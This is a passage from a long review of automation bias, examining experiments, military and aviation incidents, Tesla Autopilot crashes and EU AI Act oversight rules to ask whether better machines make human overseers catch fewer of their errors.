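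One could still object that strong automation bias hardly exists, because people who override their own judgement usually lack confidence in it and are deferring sensibly. Jovchevski and colleagues offer an experiment by Rosbach and others as an example of strong automation bias. In the experiment, 28 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, they adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. The objection applies here because the experiment did not explicitly control for the pathologists' confidence.

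Jovchevski and colleagues reply that an operator's confidence in her own judgement doesn't affect whether her trust is calibrated, and they count the 38 as cases of overtrust. But they are judging deference by its results, and even an ideal operator would sometimes defer to a wrong answer. Comparing the 38 with the 29 is more informative. It suggests that switching didn't help these experts overall, although a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

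Their imagined case of a loan officer is a better reply. He thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but he isn't confident. He defers to a scoring system that rates the applicant as high-risk, even though he knows its data underrepresent people with irregular incomes. His lack of confidence doesn't make the deference sensible, because he has a specific reason to trust the system less in this case.

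They also cite a trust game by Klingbeil and others whose results are hard to reconcile with the objection. Players judged from a partner's past choices whether the partner would cooperate, then decided, with or without advice, whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the partner very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated after receiving encouragement to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Since the label alone made the difference, these players were not responding to the quality of the advice.

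## The view that design, training and organisation decide

If a label can change how readily people follow the same advice, reliance depends on more than the quality of the advice. The fourth view holds that overtrust depends mainly on how people design a machine, train its operators and organise the work around it. Suppose two hospitals buy the same dose-checking software. One tells its nurses which patients the software handles badly and gives them time to check those doses. The other tells its nurses that the software is 99% accurate and cuts staff on the night shift. On this view, the second hospital will have more overtrust, and a better version of the software won't help much.

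Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) sort the causes of automation bias into three levels in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a later CSET brief. The first is the user, including what the operator knows about the machine and how far she trusts it and herself. The second is technical design, including the interface and how the machine reports its own problems. The third is the organisation, including its training, procedures and rules. They add that time pressure, workload and stress can lessen or worsen the bias, but leave these factors out of their analysis. They consider the problem tractable because people can change something at every level.

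They also say the challenge has grown as AI systems have become more sophisticated, which would support the first view as much as this one. In support, they mention hundreds of incidents in which organisations deployed AI and other automated systems without adequate training, clear communication or policies. But the number of incidents would also rise if organisations simply used more of these systems, so it can't show that people now trust each system too much.

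One of their examples shows why the organisation needs a level of its own. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement because of a faulty accounting system that did not involve AI. Many of them used the system every day and insisted that its figures were wrong, so teaching them to be more sceptical would not have helped. Their managers believed the system over them.

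### Drivers and what they know

Kahn and colleagues illustrate the user level with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In 2016, a few weeks before the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tried it himself. He wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable that he drove past exits while "immersed in emails or calls", and that he knew this wasn't a recommended use. McNeill must have been well informed about the car, so his lapse looks more like learned carelessness than ignorance. In learned carelessness, people pay less attention the longer nothing goes wrong.

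In the fatal crash, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later examined nearly 1,000 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal ones in which "foreseeable driver misuse" seemed to have played a role, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Calling the misuse "foreseeable" implies that Tesla's engineers should have planned for it.

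In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles, acknowledging that the controls on its Autosteer feature might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, added checks when the driver switched it on, and eventually suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues point out that the update came with no training, only a written summary that owners could skip, and that owners could ignore some of its safety features. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update had worked.

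In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found a driver two thirds responsible and Tesla one third responsible for a 2019 crash. The driver, who was using Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone and killed a young woman standing by the road. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Neither the jury nor the regulator treated overreliance on Autopilot as a problem with users alone, although Kahn and colleagues discuss it as a user problem.

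More alerts may not be enough, either. In a Volvo experiment on a test track, some drivers who had their eyes on the road still hit an obstacle because they expected the car to deal with it.

Kahn and colleagues cite a study by Chris Schwarz and others in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system tended to carry their trust over to other systems, which might be less capable. This supports the first view's claim that trust spreads, although here it spreads between machines rather than tasks.

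General knowledge of AI may have a less straightforward effect. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in an international security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to be averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overestimate their ability.

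If knowledge causes this pattern, a short briefing on AI could make an operator just confident enough to stop checking. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge and did not assign it. People who know a lot about AI probably differ from others in education and in how they approach a test, which could also explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and may not resemble a nurse who has used one program for years.

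### Two ways to build an airliner

Kahn and colleagues compare how the two largest makers of airliners design their aircraft. Airbus uses "hard" limits, which prevent pilots from commanding a manoeuvre that would damage the plane or make it uncontrollable. Boeing uses "soft" limits, which warn pilots but let them override the limit. Both kinds of aircraft are very safe, so neither philosophy seems decisive. Kahn and colleagues conclude that what matters is applying either one consistently and telling pilots about any exceptions.

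Boeing's 737 Max was such an exception. Boeing added software to help keep the plane stable and prevent stalls, but did not explain the change well to pilots. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. American investigators found that the pilots had not responded to the software's unintended actions as Boeing had assumed they would. This is a serious design failure but a poor example of automation bias, because pilots can hardly overtrust software that nobody has properly explained to them. It better fits what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse, which is automating a function without due regard for the people who have to work with it.

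The Airbus example has more to do with reliance. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched itself off over the Atlantic. The crew's actions then stalled the plane, but the crew did not recognise the stall, even though the computer announced it among many other alerts. Critics asked whether Airbus's protections had left pilots with too little practice at flying by hand. A different interface might have helped this crew understand what was happening, whatever they thought of the autopilot.

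### What the Patriot crews saw

The most detailed evidence about organisations comes from the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly jets in Iraq and Kuwait in 2003.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that had just begun its descent towards its base, killing both airmen. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like theirs. It appeared to be heading straight at them. They sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and fired when they got no reply.

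According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. Several other things had gone wrong:

- Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. A descending Tornado met them.
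- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The likeliest cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery could also have asked for a second, unencrypted code, but it had not loaded the codes.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and so could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
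- The planners who set the return routes had not allowed for the areas that Patriot batteries could fire into.

The British investigators also blamed the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but included little on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

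In Heather Roff's account, the operators let the system fire by doing nothing, but the Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile. If the ministry is right, the crew made an error of commission by acting on a wrong label. Sources also disagree about how long the crew had. The ministry says about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, says less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters for the view that organisation decides. A well-trained crew could do some checking in a minute, but almost any crew with only ten seconds would have to accept the label or ignore it.

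The second loss came on 2 April, when Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy as he flew his F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier (The Register, 2004). By then commanders had put their launchers on standby as a precaution, but an officer ordered them to "ready". The system had wrongly reported a ballistic missile. Hawley explains that Patriot's interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and when this one searched for the reported missile, it found White's jet. He doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had hit.

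An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The reliability of a label also depends on the mix of missiles and friendly aircraft that the software encounters. Suppose, with invented figures, that it never misses a real anti-radiation missile and wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 5,000 as one. In a war with 5,000 friendly aircraft and ten such missiles, ten of its 11 missile labels are right. If the enemy fires none, its only missile label is wrong. The software is equally accurate in both wars, but a crew trained to trust it would trust it appropriately in the first and far too much in the second. Only someone who knows whether the enemy is using these missiles can tell the crew which situation they are in.

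### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who then led the Army's air-defence branch, asked Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley attributed the shootdowns partly to automation bias among the crews, which he said usually involves "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". (Kahn and colleagues quote almost the same passage but credit it to Cummings.)

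He thought the problem had started before it reached the crews. Designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to monitor the result. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misidentified what it was tracking, but the crews' training and procedures never covered this. The Army drilled crews in fixed routines and evaluated them on those routines, so the crews believed they were ready for combat. It also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army board of inquiry concluded that the Army should not give such a deadly weapon to such poorly trained crews.

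Hawley had been warning the Army about this since 1992, so he was not a neutral investigator, but others agreed with much of his diagnosis. The British board blamed firing doctrine and training. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that Patriot had been given too much autonomy.

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the invasion, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly jets. That figure alarmed the Army, but it leaves out every friendly aircraft that the crews correctly let pass, so it doesn't show how often they accepted or caught a wrong label.

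### The Navy's Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, has similar functions to Patriot and can also fire by itself unless somebody stops it. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Navy organised its crews to favour human decisions, while the Army favoured the machine's. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty.

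Under the same passage of the manual, sailors who are short of time and can't get the correct response must assume that the contact is an enemy. This is close to what the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. A crew that distrusts its equipment isn't necessarily cautious, because it may still shoot when in doubt.

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had warnings of an assault that weekend. An Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

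Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of harm from a bias against automation. The crew may also have misread their displays without having any view about whether to trust them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge in a note that later Navy research pointed to the design of the interface and to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits one's expectations. Either way, the passengers would have been safer if the crew had relied on the machine's information.

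The comparison shows that two organisations can use similar machines very differently. It is much weaker evidence that the difference in policy caused a difference in overtrust. The Army used small crews in vans to protect ground troops, while the Navy had a whole ship's company, and they were fighting different enemies 15 years apart. Kahn and colleagues chose both cases because something had gone wrong, and nobody has a count of how often either service's operators accepted or rejected wrong labels. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so its caution might be a result of it, and the manual isn't evidence of how the Vincennes crew were trained.

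A comparison within the Army is more useful because it involves one organisation and one family of machines. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to prefer fighting in automatic mode and cut its crews' training. This supports the view that organisation matters, since the policy changed before the shootdowns. It also suggests that capability matters, because the Army changed its policy after it thought the machine had performed well.

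The Army came close to testing the Navy's approach directly. After the shootdowns, it added a command centre to Patriot battalions, similar in concept to the one on Aegis cruisers, so that engagement decisions would no longer rest with two people in a van. Hawley observed the trial in about 2006 and found that shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". But the test unit's training had gone badly, and its crews completed the exercises without reaching the required standard. The new command centre might have worked with better crews. If so, improving one level of an organisation achieves little while another level is still weak.

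A simpler change was a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from firing until an operator explicitly consents. Armed Forces Journal describes it as a better way to get the second look that commanders had wanted when they put their launchers on standby. It prevents the accident that killed White, in which a missile launched before anyone had chosen to fire it. It would not have saved the Tornado if, as the British say, the Patriot crew chose to fire.

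Restricting a machine can also lead to disuse. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so in Hawley's opinion the rule removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned what harm the rule would have done.

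### Experiments on remedies

In an experiment, researchers can change only the remedy and keep the machine and task the same, whereas many things change at once in wars and crashes.

One remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions of this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People either made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, had to wait for it, or had to ask for it. As a group, the three designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away.

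People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction will tend to reject the most effective ones. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more, on average, than those who don't.

Deciding before seeing the software's advice should help a nurse who would otherwise skip the chart to save effort, because she has to look at it. It should help less when a nurse works out the right dose and then defers to the software anyway. In the experiment by Rosbach and others, pathologists had made their own assessments first, and some still gave up correct estimates for the AI's wrong ones.

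Explanations have had mixed results in reducing overreliance on AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefits, and found that explanations could reduce overreliance when they made the answer to a hard task easier to check.

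This suggests a practical test for any explanation, which is whether it gives the user something specific to check. "The dose is appropriate given the patient's overall condition" gives a nurse a reason to agree but nothing to check, so it may increase her trust in wrong doses as well as right ones. With "Halved because of Tuesday's kidney result", she can look at one line of the chart and see in seconds whether the result belongs to this patient.

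Training has partly worked. Teaching Skitka's students about the two kinds of error reduced their errors of commission but not their errors of omission. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) thought Patriot crews needed much more than a warning. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, they proposed extended practice with feedback, including on cases in which the automation is unreliable, so that crews would learn to handle situations that no drill covers. The team later demonstrated this kind of training with soldiers from an operational unit and reported positive results, but gave no figures that could be compared with Skitka's. The Army made the new training equipment available to its units but mostly kept the old teaching methods.

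The training Hawley considers adequate is also hard to provide. He says a Patriot operator needs several years of full-time work to become merely competent, and the Army's personnel system usually moves people on before then.

### What European law requires

Laws often try to prevent overreliance by requiring a person to supervise the machine. The Pentagon had such a rule for Patriot, called "positive human control". Hawley and colleagues defined this as making firing decisions through conscious problem solving, without simply accepting what the system recommends. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the rule itself had never been clearly defined, and that in practice officials considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

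Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision.

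Awareness is a modest goal, since McNeill knew he shouldn't be reading emails at the wheel and Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right. The requirement to make the output interpretable may do more, if providers supply explanations that people can quickly check. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles cover all three levels in Kahn and colleagues' account, but neither sets the share of errors that overseers must catch or requires anyone to measure it.

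These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply most of them from August 2026, but amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes and leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety legislation, so Article 14 would not directly govern Patriot, Aegis, Autopilot or an airliner's cockpit.

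### Whether the remedies outlast an upgrade

The experiments on thinking first and on explanations did not follow the same people through a series of increasingly capable systems. So even if one of these remedies works well with today's systems, the experiments can't show whether the benefit would last.

A remedy could become harder to justify as the software improves, even if its effect on the operator stays the same. Suppose that making a nurse decide first takes an extra minute per dose and raises the share of software errors she catches by 20 percentage points. If the software is wrong on 10% of doses, 1,000 extra minutes prevent 20 errors, or 50 minutes per error. If a new version is wrong on 1%, the same 1,000 minutes prevent two errors, or 500 minutes per error. A hospital might then reasonably drop the remedy, or keep it only for the patients whom the software still handles badly.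 The second option would require someone to identify those patients after every update.

Explanations could lose their effect altogether. An explanation that cites one kidney result is easy to check. But a more capable system may base a dose on 50 results, and no short explanation would be both complete and easy to check.

Patriot provides the longest record of how training changes as a machine improves. Each upgrade made the system more complex and moved its crews further from operating it towards supervising it, but their training stayed much the same. After one major upgrade, the Army's evaluators concluded that the system demanded more of its operators than the current training standard provided. Even changes intended to give the crews more control required more training. In 2017 Hawley reported that crews now practised situations like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's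 labels, but that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

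## Does a better machine make people worse at catching its errors?

The four views differ first on the factual question of whether operators catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as it improves. As the examples of the nurse's software showed, a lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through in total or that operators trust the machine more than its reliability warrants, though people often infer both.

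If people catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as it improves, they may be overtrusting it more, or they may be reasonably relying on it more. An experiment that measures only that share can't distinguish between these explanations, and few of the relevant experiments measured much else.

### Machines that fail less often

In 1993, May and colleagues varied the reliability of an automated system and found that people detected more of its failures when it was less reliable. But even at low reliability, people detected fewer failures than when they worked without automation. So using automation at all caused part of the loss, and higher reliability added to it. In a flight simulation with low, moderate and high reliability, 120 nonpilots also showed more complacency when reliability was high and constant.

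Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies of highly reliable automation, which is closer to real equipment. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring an automated system. The studies examined the effects of system reliability, monitoring complexity, experience with the system, and trust. People who trusted the system more tended to monitor it less well. Bailey's (2004) doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, concluded that when systems are highly reliable, complex tasks and long experience "may severely impair" people's ability to notice unexpected states.

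The link between trust and poor monitoring is only a correlation, and these people may have trusted the system no more than it deserved.

### Rare errors are easy to miss

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear, even without a machine to trust. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

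The rarity of a better machine's errors could explain why people catch a smaller share of them. When errors are rarer, a checker gives up the search sooner or demands stronger evidence before she calls something wrong.

Demanding stronger evidence can be the right policy. Suppose each output gives the nurse an impression of wrongness, which she can score as a number. The scores of correct outputs average 0 and those of wrong outputs average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and a false accusation counts as much as a missed error, she should call an output wrong when its score exceeds

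t = 1.5 + ln((1 − p)/p)/3

where p is the machine's error rate. As p falls, the threshold t rises, and more real errors fall below it:

| Error rate | Share of errors missed | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 22 |
| 1% | 51% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 79% | 0.8 |

This nurse knows the machine's error rate exactly, so her trust matches its reliability. As errors become rarer, she still catches a much smaller share of them, though fewer get through in total. If half the outputs were wrong, she would miss 7% of the errors, as Wolfe's participants did. When 1% are wrong, she misses a larger share than they did, so they may have been more watchful than this ideal. When a missed overdose is much worse than a needless query, she should set a lower threshold for querying. She would then miss fewer errors at every error rate, but the share she misses would still rise as errors became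 rarer.

The catch rate can therefore fall without any overtrust. To attribute the fall to overtrust, researchers would have to show that people miss more errors than the rarity of those errors explains.

### Machines that do more of the work

Designers also improve machines by having them do more of the task. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids that gave identical diagnoses but differed in how much they did afterwards. Fifty-six engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and had to diagnose and repair its faults. One group of 14 had no aid, and the other groups each used one of the three. The first aid only named the fault, the second also listed the right actions, and the third also carried them out once the student agreed. The researchers warned the students that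 the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis against the system's readings.

The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed that fault correctly. In the three aided groups, ordered from least to most automation, six, seven and five of the 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Having an aid made a large difference, but the researchers detected no effect from the level of automation. With groups this small, they could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between levels.

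The students with the most automated aid did accept diagnoses faster, in about 21 seconds compared with 28 for the other aided groups, and for the hardest faults they tended to skip checks that involved adjusting the system. This didn't lead more of them to follow the wrong diagnosis.

Of the 18 students who followed the aid when it was wrong, 11 had opened every reading they needed to catch the error. They spent as little time on each reading as they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who noticed the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". These 11 would have seemed careful if judged only by how often they looked at the evidence.

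In a second experiment, 88 students used the most automated aid. Some saw it give five correct diagnoses before the critical error, and others saw 20. Half of each group also saw it fail once at the start.

| Correct diagnoses just before the critical error | Had not seen a failure | Had seen one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed the error | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing one early failure reduced the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from about 20% to 5%. A longer run of successes made no significant difference, and students who had never seen a failure made fewer errors after the longer run. This fits poorly with both learned carelessness and the low-prevalence effect, which would each predict more errors after 20 successes than after five. Twenty diagnoses in a couple of hours may be too few for either to develop.

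After the early failure, students' trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They still opened 97% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. An operator can thus regain trust in a machine without checking it less.

Only one of the 11 students who followed the critical error deferred to the aid knowing that the readings contradicted it. Six had not checked everything. The other four had opened all the readings but couldn't report them correctly, and three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Some of the pilots in the false fire alert experiment similarly "remembered" evidence that had never appeared.

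The finding about early failure matters most for machines that rarely fail in use. The remedy may be easy, since a hospital can show its nurses a failure during training.

### The higher the tree

Wickens, an engineering psychologist, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it stands. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, his 2021 talk for NASA, supports this with a meta-analysis he published in 2014 with Onnasch, Manzey and Li. They combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported the size of their effects, so they ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

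With more automation, performance improved while the machine was working (an average correlation of 0.51 over 16 experiments). When the machine broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had used more automation did worse (an average correlation of −0.34 over nine experiments). The second result measures how well people take over from a machine that has plainly stopped, so it bears more on loss of skill than on catching errors. A nurse could be very good at spotting wrong doses and still be slow to calculate the right ones.

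The researchers counted errors of omission and commission as part of situation awareness. Across 11 experiments, the correlation between more automation and situation awareness was −0.29, which was barely significant. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, was unaffected in four, and rose in two.

They also concluded that the damage is greatest when a machine goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation for taking over by hand was −0.90, but only two of the six measured takeover, and both came from Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch. Jamieson and Skraaning question more generally whether data of this kind can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

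Individual experiments disagree about the effect of giving an aid a larger role in decisions. Manzey and colleagues cite one by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, in which pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft. An inaccurate aid harmed the pilots' decisions more when it recommended an action than when it only described the ice. But in an experiment by Bernd Lorenz and others, people whose aid would act unless they vetoed it spent longer checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only gave advice. The veto came with a fixed waiting period, so they may have spent longer checking only because they had the time.

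Wickens's talk describes an experiment in which people steered a simulated robotic arm by hand, by following a guiding line on the screen, or by supervising an autopilot that followed the line. After six trials without a fault, everyone received wrong coordinates that led towards a table. Results with the autopilot had been the best on ordinary trials but were the worst on this one. The guiding line had also improved results on ordinary trials, and it made them only slightly worse when it was wrong.

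He then describes air traffic controllers who worked with a tool that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the tool sent one aircraft towards another. Half of the 48 participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft's heights, and they coped much better with this first failure. They also did slightly better when the tool was right. Both groups used the same tool, so this supports the view that how much an operator misses can depend on design.

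### Recruiters with better and worse AI

People most often cite Dell'Acqua's experiment as evidence that better AI can do harm. His paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, starts with a mathematical model. An AI gives a recruiter a signal about whether a candidate is good. She can act on the signal, or read the application properly and be certain of the right answer. The right answer is worth 1 to her and the effort of reading subtracts C, so she reads only when the signal leaves her chance of being right below 1 − C.

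If C is 0.1, a recruiter with a poor AI that always leaves her 70% sure reads every application and gets them all right. With a better AI that leaves her 92% sure, she doesn't read them and gets 8% wrong. With a perfect AI, she gets them all right again. Better AI can therefore make decisions worse until it is nearly perfect. But the recruiter with the better AI has chosen sensibly, since 0.92 without effort is worth more to her than 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 with it, so in this model people don't overtrust the AI. The result also depends on effort guaranteeing the right answer, which it seldom does.

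To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide whom to interview for a job that needed mathematical ability. Each judged 44 applications describing real people whose scores on a mathematics test he knew. He randomly gave recruiters a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or none, and told those with an AI how good it was. His main analysis covers the last 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

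Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than any other group, including those without AI. They were also less likely to follow the AI's advice than recruiters with the 85% AI. People therefore put in less effort with the better AI than with the worse one, but part of that gap arose because the worse AI made people work harder than they would have without AI.

The effect on decisions is much less clear. In the critical blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from the published results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The one-point gap between the two AIs was statistically significant only when Dell'Acqua accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision, a measure he had also registered in advance. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's claim, in a popular book, that recruiters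 with high-quality AI did worse than those with none, but Dell'Acqua reports that they did better.

Collins also points out that the two descriptions of the AI differed in wording as well as percentage. Recruiters were told that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the worse AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". They may have reacted to the tone. He expects the result on effort to hold up better than the result on accuracy.

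His other objection is that the recruiters should have relied on the better AI more, at least on this task. If they had always followed it, they would have been right 85% of the time. They were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have rejected at least one in eight of its correct recommendations. That makes the experiment as much an example of disuse as of overreliance.

Still, the published figures give some evidence that recruiters with the better AI caught a smaller share of its errors. If a recruiter's accuracy is A, the AI's error rate is e and she catches a share c of its errors, she follows the AI in a share A + e(1 − 2c) of cases. This differs from her accuracy because she is right when she overrules an error and wrong when she accepts one. If those with the better AI caught 30% of its errors, they followed it 80.4% of the time. The other group followed its AI less often than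 that, which is possible only if it caught more than 40%. By the same reasoning, the worse AI's users had the higher catch rate unless the better AI's users caught more than 55%. This calculation relies on Collins's estimates and on rounded error rates, so a direct count of the errors each group caught would be much better evidence.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a 2018 Volvo test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues, is another common source for the claim that better automation makes people worse supervisors. In three experiments, 106 people drove for about half an hour in a car with highly reliable automation that they were supposed to supervise. The car in front then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond to it.

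Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Neither explicit instructions about the system's limits nor reminders that kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel prevented this. Unlike the students who opened readings without taking them in, these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to handle it. This is close to overtrust in the strict sense, because they were wrong about what the car would do in that situation.

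However, the 28% comes from one highly reliable system, so we can't tell from it how many drivers would have crashed with a less reliable one that had recently braked late. The meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings comparing partly automated driving with ordinary driving as mixed, including those on whether drivers look away from the road more when the automation is on.

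### Robots that look more capable

A machine might also gain trust by seeming more sophisticated without performing any better. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated drone strikes. People saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, they answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

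In the first experiment, 66 people worked with a life-sized humanoid robot and 69 with a projection of it. When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58.3% of the time, and its physical presence had no effect. Their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but only 53.8% were right after the robot disagreed.

The second experiment had 423 participants online and compared three virtual robots:

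| Robot | Participants | Changed their answer when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that spoke and gestured | 146 | 67.9% |
| Plain machine that spoke the same lines | 139 | 68.9% |
| Plain machine that gave its verdict as text | 138 | 65.1% |

People deferred readily to all three robots, which stands out more than the differences between them. The two talkative robots had slightly more influence than the silent one, and the human shape added nothing. Holbrook and colleagues think even this small difference deserves attention when lives are at stake.

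The experiment is a weaker test of apparent sophistication than it looks, because participants rated the humanoid no more intelligent than the plain machines, with all three scoring about four out of five. Participants who rated their robot more intelligent did change their answers more often, but they gave these ratings after the task and may have been justifying those changes. A fairer test would need a robot that people considered stupid.

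People also had no way to check the robot, because they never learned whether an answer was right and the picture no longer showed its symbol. Deferring to a machine that says it can process images is more understandable here than in the life-support simulation, where people could see the correct readings with a click.

### Share missed, number missed, and trust

| Study | What differed | Catch rate | Total wrong decisions | Trust |
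|---|---|---|---|---|
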